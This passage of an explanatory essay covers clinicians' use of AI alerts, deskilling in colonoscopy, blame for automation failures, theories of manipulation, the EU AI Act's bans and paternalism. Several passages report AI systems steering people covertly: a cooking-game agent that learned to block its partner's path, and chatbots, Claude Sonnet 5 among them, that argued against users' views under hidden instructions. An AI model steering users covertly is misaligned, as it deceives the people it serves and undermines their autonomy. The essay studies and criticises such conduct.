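Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8 percent of them. Yet the clinicians followed the advice fully only 19.5 percent of the time, followed part of it 57.3 percent of the time and ignored it 23.2 percent of the time. The experts thought that 71.6 percent of these responses were not justified. Better use of the same alerts might therefore help patients more than a better model would. But the trial does not show why clinicians didn't follow good advice, and some may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes.

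### Loss of skill

After a program showed chess players the best move, they made more mistakes on the moves that followed. Months of help could do more lasting damage if people stop practising what the machine does for them. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, is a good way to test this, because hospitals already record how often each doctor finds adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen usually raises this rate. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients with the AI and 40.4 percent without it.

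In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced this kind of AI, and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5).

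One possible mechanism is a narrower search. In another study that Zhou cites, people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over a shorter distance when the AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something.

The Polish researchers compared two periods rather than two randomized groups, so something else may have changed between them. Zhou notes that the patients differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. But the result is harder to dismiss because the second period had a higher share of men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, so the rate should have risen. However, the number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

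A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
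|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group was detectably better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they learned little from it, and removing it revealed no loss of skill. The estimates rule out a fall in the odds of detection as large as the Polish one, but the two studies measured different things. AI mostly helps doctors find tiny polyps, and the Norwegian measure excludes those under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot them. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

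Even help that leaves skill intact may direct attention to the wrong things. In a three-year Japanese study, doctors kept getting better at finding adenomas without AI. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in colonoscopies without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the AI may have distracted them with trivial growths. The study matched similar patients instead of randomizing them, so the groups may have differed in their risk of cancer, but the gap is too large to ignore. If the AI did distract doctors, a measure that counts every adenoma equally would count that as an improvement.

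### Who takes the blame?

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

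The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it. The Lion Air pilots were in a similar position, since Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

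Under Elish's argument, the nearest person can still be at fault. The Uber driver could have watched the road. But people are bad at staying alert for hours while a machine does nearly everything correctly, and the company chose to depend on the driver doing so. Blaming only the driver leaves the company free to give the next driver the same task.

A person who makes the final decision has more control than a safety driver, but advice can still change how others judge them. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard treatment instead did not improve their judgment of the doctor in the same way.

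This can give doctors a reason to follow advice that they believe is wrong. Suppose a doctor expects three times as much blame for harm after refusing correct advice as for harm after following wrong advice. If p is the probability that the advice is right, following it brings less expected blame whenever:

1 − p < 3p

This holds for any p above 25 percent, so the doctor would be safer from blame following advice that had a 70 percent chance of being wrong, even though the patient would be better off if the doctor refused it. A record of every rejected alert could have this effect even if the hospital kept it only to improve the software. The hospital would reduce the imbalance if it reviewed accepted advice that turned out badly as carefully as it reviewed rejected advice.

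### Thinking first and adaptive help

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's can keep them thinking. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a hospital that let its staff choose might end up with the least effective design.

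People who form their own opinion first may still combine it poorly with the machine's. In one version of the X-ray experiment, radiologists assessed the cases alone before they saw the AI's estimates, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected accuracy. Asking people for their own judgment first also takes time, which a pilot about to hit the ground does not have.

Buçinca and her colleagues have since built a system that adjusts how much it helps based on the person's skill, how much they enjoy thinking hard, and the AI's confidence in its answer. It can show a full recommendation, give only part of an explanation, or withhold the answer. Using reinforcement learning, it tries these options and learns from the results which one works best in each situation. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) described the system in August 2026.

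The researchers tested the adaptive system in two online experiments with 316 and 964 people, who chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. In both, participants made more accurate decisions with it than with a system that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases they also did better than either people or the AI alone, which the radiologists had not done. No participant was treating a real patient or working a night shift, and the system relied on a questionnaire and a skills test that a busy clinic might not have time for.

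The researchers also trained a version to help people learn instead of maximizing their accuracy on the current case. The two aims can conflict, because an answer that helps today's patient may deprive a trainee of practice that would help later patients. A teaching hospital would have to decide how to balance the two aims, because data about the trainee can't determine how much today's patient should give up for later ones.

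## When does steering become manipulation, and what do the rules forbid?

A program that withholds an answer to make a trainee doctor think harder is steering the trainee, but most people would call that teaching. They would call it manipulation if the program withheld part of a scan so that the trainee would order a more profitable test. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, but lawmakers and AI developers have already written rules.

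The competing accounts are easier to compare with an example. Suppose a kitchen robot is trying to get its human partner to serve a finished pot of soup instead of fetching onions for the next one. The robot can ask, put a plate within the partner's reach, or silently block the way to the onions until the partner gives up and turns to the soup. The program in the cooking game described earlier learned to use plates and block paths in much the same way.

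### Four accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as a message would if it flashed past too quickly to notice but still made people buy a drink. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) points out that few real cases look like that. Someone who makes a friend feel guilty until she lends him money has not bypassed her reasoning. A broader definition could include every influence other than evidence and argument. That would cover the guilt trip, but also a job applicant in a suit, since one day's clothes reveal almost nothing about how a person works.

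Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. In 1996, Robert Noggle described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. This explains why Iago, who plants false suspicions and groundless jealousy in Othello, is a clear example of a manipulator. It does not cover a teenager who nags for a new phone until the parents give in, because the parents may believe nothing false and feel nothing out of place.

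Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standard counts. Suppose the robot has a broken thermometer and says that cold soup is hot. The partner now has a false belief, which may be enough for manipulation if the standard is objective. If the influencer must regard the belief as false, the robot has only made a mistake. Applying that second standard to a machine requires some way to establish what the machine takes to be true.

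Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure short of force. In a medical example that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave in 1986, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. However, a con artist can manipulate a victim without any pressure, by directing attention away from the small print, so most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as pressure may also be too broad, since a shop that openly charges for bags puts pressure on its customers without manipulating them. Joel Rudinow proposed a narrower version in 1978, in which pressure is manipulative only if it plays on a supposed weakness of the person.

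Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation works by targeting weaknesses in how a person decides, and they consider the loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any loss of money. The nagging teenager is a counterexample to their definition too, because the parents can hardly fail to notice the nagging. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is just as obvious.

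The accounts give different verdicts on the robot:

| Account | Asking the partner to serve the soup | Putting a plate within reach | Silently blocking the way to the onions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if the partner picks up the plate without thinking | Probably not, since the partner thinks about how to respond |
| Trickery | Not manipulation if the request is honest | Not manipulation, since the soup is ready | Manipulation if the robot makes the obstruction look like an accident |
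| Pressure | Not manipulation unless the robot nags | Not manipulation | Manipulation, at least on the broad version |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the partner could not easily tell why the plate is there | Manipulation if the partner could not easily tell why the robot is there |

An honest request passes every test, but the robot could also manipulate with words. It might claim that the soup will spoil within a minute, or make the partner feel guilty about keeping diners waiting.

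Blocking the onions is closer to mild coercion than to manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation, which distorts the way a person decides, from coercion, which interferes with the person's options. The robot removes an option, at least briefly, and a partner who then turns to the soup is responding sensibly to the situation. Blocking becomes more like manipulation if the partner thinks the robot is merely clumsy, because the partner then has no reason to object.

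Michael Klenk's 2022 account is stricter for machines. For Klenk, a manipulator is careless about whether a method of influence shows the other person a reason to act. A program that picks whichever act most often gets the soup served is careless in this way. On Klenk's view, even a spoken request from the program could be manipulative if it chose the words only because they work.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition can cover every case and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that provoked the complaint and ask whether it is a problem than to define manipulation. In the robot's case, people might object that it hides its reason for standing there and that its partner cannot reach the onions. The designers could meet both objections without defining manipulation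 by having the robot explain itself and move when asked.

### Can a nudge give someone a reason?

The plate on the counter is a nudge, and philosophers have argued about nudges more than about any other form of steering. Some defenders of nudges say they are unavoidable. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the 90 percent survival rate or the 10 percent death rate first, and more patients agree to the operation when they hear about survival. These defenders argue that if some influence is inevitable, it is not wrong to choose it deliberately.

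The Stanford entry answers with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, a plate has to go somewhere, but that does not justify every reason for choosing where to put it.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also questions whether nudges are inevitable. Many choices are presented in a certain way without anyone intending to influence them, just as many old cities grew without a planner. Koralus adds that changes of wording often make little difference, and cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence for nudging once it corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But that analysis averages over very different nudges, and the default in the basket game had a large effect.

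The philosopher Neil Levy offers another defence of nudges, arguing that many of them work by giving people reasons. When an employer enrols staff in a pension plan by default, the staff can take this as a sign that somebody who knows about pensions thinks the plan suits most people. That is a kind of advice, and following good advice is rational even for someone who does not stop to think about it. The plate can work in the same way. One cook might put it beside a second cook to signal that the soup is ready, and the second cook would be right to act on the signal.

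One objection is that people may respond to a nudge in the same way whether or not it carries good advice. Players in the basket game took the default about as often whether or not it was the best choice. They had little information about how the game chose the default, so this does not prove they were unreasonable. But if people would take the default just as often after learning that a random draw or a salesperson had set it, they are not treating it as advice. Levy's argument is therefore strongest when whoever sets the nudge sincerely believes in the recommendation, and when people would give it less weight if they learned otherwise. A plate that appears whenever the robot's goal is to keep its partner away from the onions, whether or not any soup is ready, would meet neither condition.

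### Nudges made for one person

When a cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, every customer sees the same nudge, so they can discuss it and complain. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that a computer tailors to each person and keeps updating. The system records a person's responses and uses them, along with patterns among millions of other users, to change what that person sees next. Its owner can also reuse the data for other purposes.

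Suppose half of an app's users respond better to messages about deadlines and half to messages about what their friends are doing. Each kind of message changes the behaviour of 20 percent of the people it suits and 4 percent of the rest. If the app sends everyone the same message, it will move 12 percent of its users. If it learns which message suits each person, it will move 20 percent, and no user will know what the others saw.

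A system can exploit stress even if its designer has no theory of how stress affects people. Whatever the average effect, one person might accept bad offers more often after a sleepless night. A program with access to their heart rate or typing speed could learn to send offers at those times without being told to look for them. An app designed to help could use the same pattern to delay the offers until the next day. How an app uses the pattern depends on its goal, which users usually cannot inspect.

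There is less evidence that personalisation makes persuasion much stronger. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages tailored to the reader changed political attitudes, but not much more than a single generic message did. This finding counts against the strongest fears about political advertising, but less against Yeung's concern, because a message tailored once is different from a system that learns from one person's behaviour for months.

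Koralus worries that if people let such systems frame most of their choices, they may stop forming their own priorities, and society may lose the variety of separate judgments that helps it discover its mistakes. He would rather have AI ask people questions that help them reach their own conclusions. Such questions resemble an attention signal and have the same drawbacks.

### Does steering have to be secret to work?

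On the hidden-influence account, secrecy makes steering wrong. If steering worked only in secret, designers would have to choose between honesty and results. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, recruited registered voters in three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

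They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

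Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes in an imaginary referendum. Covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The groups differed in more than secrecy, so the tenfold difference in persuasion does not measure the effect of secrecy alone. For four in ten people in the covert group, basic income never came up in conversation, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. When it did come up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately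 afterwards, when it was probably strongest.

They could correct for the missed conversations. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who received it because of the instructions was about:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity doesn't fully explain the difference. A brief aside, secret or not, probably persuades less than a sustained argument.

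Another part of the study suggests that a hidden slant can work when the subject is certain to come up. During the practice weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. People often ask a chatbot directly which phone plan to buy or how to treat an injury, so a company slanting such advice would not have to wait for the subject to come up by chance.

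Covert argument also had a downside for the chatbot's provider. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not send noticeably fewer messages during the experiment.

Open persuasion by AI can be very powerful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people including professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. Supplying information appeals to reason rather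 than bypassing it, but a listener who receives it faster than they can check it may have to take much of it on trust.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does not seem to protect them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with people who believed they were talking to either an AI or another person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not change how persuasive they were.

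Those labels identify who wrote a message but don't disclose that it was designed to steer the reader. In other experiments, researchers disclosed the nudge itself. In 2015, George Loewenstein and his colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide, on a form that had a default answer. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand and others afterwards, when they could still change their answers. The default influenced both groups anyway. In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and his colleagues used a default amount to nudge people in a laboratory to give money for reducing carbon emissions. Explaining the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

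These results weaken the excuse that a nudge has to be secret to work. The robot could probably explain why it was putting a plate on the counter, and the soup would be served just as often. The results also show the limits of disclosure. A notice means the influence is no longer hidden, but people may still follow a bad default after reading it because they don't care enough to change it or can't tell how far it has swayed them. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar found in 2016 that a default lost more of its influence when people had to state their own preferences first. Asking the partner what needs doing next would therefore protect them better than a sign explaining the plate.

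### What the EU's AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. Point (a) of Article 5(1) covers manipulative techniques, and point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* split each ban into four conditions. A practice is illegal only if it meets all four and the technique or exploitation plausibly leads to the harm.

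| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) | Does silently blocking the onions meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Same | Yes |
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Arguable under (a); not under (b) if the partner has no such vulnerability |
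| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Doubtful |
| Harm | The result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be | Same | No |

The method could be considered manipulative because the Commission describes manipulative techniques broadly, as ones that aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. A plate that distracted the partner from the onions might also count as subliminal, since the Commission's examples include drawing attention to one thing so that a person misses another. Whether the partner can still make an informed decision is also debatable, because the Commission says being informed includes knowing how the AI might affect one's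 behaviour, and the partner doesn't know this. But the Commission also requires a substantial effect, and choosing soup over onions is a small matter.

Serving soup injures nobody, so the harm condition is not met and the robot may ask, place the plate or block the way without breaking Article 5. That could change if the pot were too heavy for the partner to carry safely and the robot hid this. Serious burns would count as significant harm, although the Commission considers bruises and temporary discomfort too minor in most cases.

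Because of this condition, the Act bans manipulation only when it is harmful. Steering that leaves people better off, or only slightly worse off, is outside Article 5 however well hidden it is. It may still break other laws. EU consumer law, for instance, prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change what an average consumer buys, whether or not they cause significant harm.

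Good intentions are no defence if the harm is serious. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot designed to encourage a healthy life. If the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and pushes some of them into exercising without rest or water, it can fall under the ban. The Commission also includes techniques that a system learns from its training data or from feedback, which matters for programs that learn by themselves how to influence people, like the one in the cooking game. However, the Commission would not treat a technique as purposeful if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

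Point (b) covers more methods, because the influence need not be hidden or deceptive. The Commission mentions a care robot that takes advantage of older people's situation and forces them into activities, causing serious psychological harm. If the kitchen robot kept a frail resident away from the onions day after day to enforce a diet, and the resident's mental health suffered badly, it would not matter whether the robot did so openly or secretly.

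Acute stress is not on the list of vulnerabilities in point (b). The Commission also excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, and the same reasoning would seem to exclude acute stress. A system that exploited stress could still fall under point (a), since the Commission says that manipulative techniques often exploit "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. But a regulator would have to show that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to decide, and the mixed evidence on stress could make that difficult.

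A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). A 2026 revision added two more prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) links the new bans to the protection of children and mentions AI systems that generate or alter realistic images and video.

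### Standards and developers' own rules

Engineers have tried to deal with steering that falls short of serious harm. In 2017, the IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards, started project P7008 on ethically driven nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. The project defines a nudge as an open or hidden suggestion or manipulation meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than the usual definition, and all three of the robot's acts fit it, including the spoken request. The project aims to describe typical nudges and set out ethical methods for designing systems that use them. IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, so the project could guide designers but could not by itself force them to comply.

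AI developers also write rules for their own models, and some of these are stricter than Article 5 because they apply even without serious harm. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis.

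Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also includes a test for doubtful cases. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. A robot that followed this rule could ask its partner to serve the soup, and could put out a plate if it was willing to explain why. It could not pretend to be a clumsy obstacle, even if doing so led to a good result and harmed nobody.

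A model won't necessarily follow a written rule. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two models Velez and colleagues used, argued covertly against users' views when given hidden instructions to do so. That is hard to reconcile with the test of disclosure. Outsiders can check for this kind of failure because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a sudden slant in its answers. A nudge that only one user sees would be harder to detect this way.

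Both companies also have rules for people in distress. OpenAI wants its models to respond supportively to someone who may be suicidal, encourage them to seek help and provide crisis contacts. If someone seems to be in imminent danger, its models should offer safety advice but not jump to conclusions or intervene outside the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even if the business that deployed it has restricted its topics. When a legal activity would endanger only the person who asks about it, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. In the terms used for other machines, these rules permit attention signals and action signals but almost no overrides.

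## When is it right to steer people for their own good?

If a car refuses to take its owner to a casino and truthfully explains why, it deceives nobody, but the owner can still object that how they spend their evening and money is their own business. Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism.

Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A person X acts paternalistically toward a person Y by doing Z if:

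- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does this without Y's consent;
- X does it only because X believes it will benefit Y.

The casino car meets all three conditions if its designers' reasons count as X's. An emergency brake that protects a pedestrian is not paternalistic, because it benefits someone other than the driver. A speed limiter that an insurer fits to reduce its own costs is not paternalistic either. A route recommendation probably does not interfere with anyone's liberty, since the driver can ignore it. The consent condition covers people who have had no chance to agree or refuse, such as a pilot who has fainted. But a pilot who knows about an automatic recovery system and leaves it on may have consented to it.

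### The unsafe bridge

An act can meet this definition and still be right. The best-known example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

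Mill's answer changes if the bridge is merely dangerous instead of certain to give way. The man may have a good reason to take the risk, and only he can judge whether it is good enough, so others should warn him and then let him go.

Mill made an exception that allows others to do more than warn a child, a delirious person, or someone whose excitement or absorption is "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". The last case could include people under stress, but Mill did not explain how to recognise it. If a racing pulse counted as enough evidence, a machine could be allowed to overrule most people sitting an exam, including those who can still reason well.

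### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, developed Mill's answer into a theory. Arneson explains this theory and argues against it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist will also protect competent adults from choices that are fully voluntary. At the bridge, a soft paternalist may hold the man long enough to tell him about the danger, but must let go if he understands it and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist may keep holding him.

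Feinberg held that a choice can be more or less voluntary. Threats, mistakes about important facts, faulty reasoning and emotions that prevent clear thought make it less voluntary, as do fatigue, pain and severe time pressure. Hardly any choice is free of all these, and Feinberg did not require it to be. For example, judges at a diving contest have about a minute to decide, and a person with a headache can choose perfectly well to take an aspirin.

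Feinberg instead set a standard that rises with the size, likelihood and permanence of the harm. By that standard, somebody should grab the arm of a person who mistakes arsenic for salt, but not of a person who mistakes cherry jam for strawberry.

This sliding standard is open to abuse. An observer who thinks a summit is not worth dying for could set a standard of voluntariness that no mountaineer could meet. Feinberg saw that this would bring back hard paternalism under another name. He allowed observers to ask whether the person knows about a safer way to reach the same goal, but not to judge the choice less voluntary because they would not want that goal themselves.

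Feinberg lists agitation and time pressure among the conditions that can make a choice less voluntary, and so help justify interference. But the experiments on stress found modest harm to working memory, little or no average change in attitudes to risk, and in one case better decisions. A machine would get better grounds for interfering by asking the person a simple factual question than by measuring their pulse. Suppose that 10 percent of choices in some situation rest on a mistake that the person would want someone to correct, and that a racing pulse is 1.2 times as common among people making such a mistake as among the rest. Detecting a racing pulse then raises the probability of a mistake from 10 to about 12 percent. If a wrong answer to the factual question is nine times as common among those making a mistake, hearing one raises the probability from 10 to 50 percent.

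Complexity gives a clearer reason to intervene, because it often leaves people with false beliefs. An employee who picks a dominated health plan because they believe it is cheaper has not really chosen to pay more. But most people who pack a van also miss the best load, and a loss of 2 or 3 percent doesn't justify taking over the packing. Giving people the facts is usually enough to correct a false belief, and once the employee has seen what each plan would cost, a soft paternalist has no further reason to interfere.

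Some people would not want even this much protection. Feinberg thought that a choice that is not voluntary enough is hardly the person's own. Arneson calls this an exaggeration, because a person's settled character may include a habit of deciding on impulse. A machine that always made such a person wait would be protecting them from their own character.

### Correcting means and correcting ends

Dworkin distinguishes correcting a person's means from correcting their ends. Suppose a man is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float to the ground. Stopping him corrects his means, because he wants to land safely and has chosen a way that will fail. Now suppose another man is about to jump because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. If we stop him because we think spontaneity is not worth dying for, we are correcting his ends.

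The distinction between correcting people's means and overriding their ends differs from the one between soft and hard paternalism. Someone may value safety far above convenience, know exactly what a seat belt does, and still not bother to fasten it. Forcing them to wear it corrects only their means, but it is hard paternalism because they know what they are doing. A helmet law, by contrast, overrides the ends of a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in their hair to a longer life.

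Machines are better placed to correct how people pursue their goals than the goals themselves, because facts can expose a miscalculation but cannot show that a goal is wrong. However, the same behaviour can come from a poor choice of means or an unusual goal, as the dispute over true preferences showed. *Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper on AI and human flourishing, asks whether the user, a community, a company or a democratic institution has the standing to define a good life when a system's assessment conflicts with what its user wants. It treats this as a question that technical work alone cannot answer.

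Arneson thinks that hard paternalism is sometimes right. He argues that no right is so strong that it must be upheld whatever the consequences. The right to one's property covers a spare shirt button, but hardly anyone would let a person die to protect a button. The right to run one's own life also covers matters of very different importance. If an interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous, Arneson calls it fanaticism to forbid the interference absolutely.

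The argument is convincing for seat belts, but much less so when the person and the observer disagree about whether a burden is slight. A blood transfusion takes a few hours and can save a life, but for a Jehovah's Witness it may be a grave violation of faith. A machine that weighed only the hours against the years of life gained would misjudge this case because it would leave out the patient's faith.

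### Nudges, choice engines and bans

In 2003, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to avoid this conflict with libertarian paternalism, which steers people toward choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves" but leaves every option open. In Save More Tomorrow, a plan Thaler devised with the economist Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Their take-home pay never falls because of it, and they can leave the plan when they like. By Dworkin's definition this is hardly paternalism, since it interferes with nobody's liberty. Dworkin remarks that "benevolence" would describe it as well.

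The case for such schemes is strong when people already have the goal and keep failing to act on it. But "as judged by themselves" does not specify when people make that judgment. A worker who orders an apple on Monday for delivery the following week may want chocolate when the day comes, then regret it an hour later. A designer who consults only Monday's judgment favors it over the one the worker makes on delivery day. Dworkin reports another objection, that some nudges work through the same weakness they are meant to offset. For example, an employee who stays in a good pension plan out of inertia has learned nothing that would help them leave a bad one.

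Sunstein has since extended the idea to AI in *Brave new world?*, which proposes "choice engines" to help consumers who lack information or choose in biased ways. They would mainly target what he calls internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves. Suppose one refrigerator costs €400 plus €120 a year in electricity, and another costs €600 plus €70 a year. Over ten years the second saves €300, which a shopper who looks only at the price tag will miss. For a tenant who will leave the refrigerator behind in two years, the first is cheaper by €100. Unlike a single rule for everyone, a choice engine could ask how long each shopper will keep the refrigerator.

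Sunstein also thinks the engines could take account of harm to others, and could sometimes require a choice as well as recommend one. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that they are compatible with the liberal commitment to free choice. But he warns that they might have biases of their own, and that ill-informed or self-interested people might use them to exploit consumers.

*Brave New Nudge*, by the Cosmos Institute, objects that the engines could do harm even if every recommendation were good. Someone who follows them for a decade keeps the right to refuse but may lose the ability to judge when to do so. This is plausible, though the evidence on doctors who used AI for months is mixed, and nobody has tracked consumers for ten years. The objection is weaker for decisions like which refrigerator to buy, since few people develop their character that way, but someone who lets a machine choose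 their friends or their work may never find out what they care about.

The American philosopher Sarah Conly thinks Thaler and Sunstein are too timid. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that if people choose bad means to their own ends, and many still do so after a nudge, the state should sometimes forbid the bad option. She would ban cigarettes, for instance. A ban is open, and unlike many nudges, it does not rely on the biases it is supposed to correct. Conly would allow a ban only where it serves people's own long-term goals and does more good than harm.

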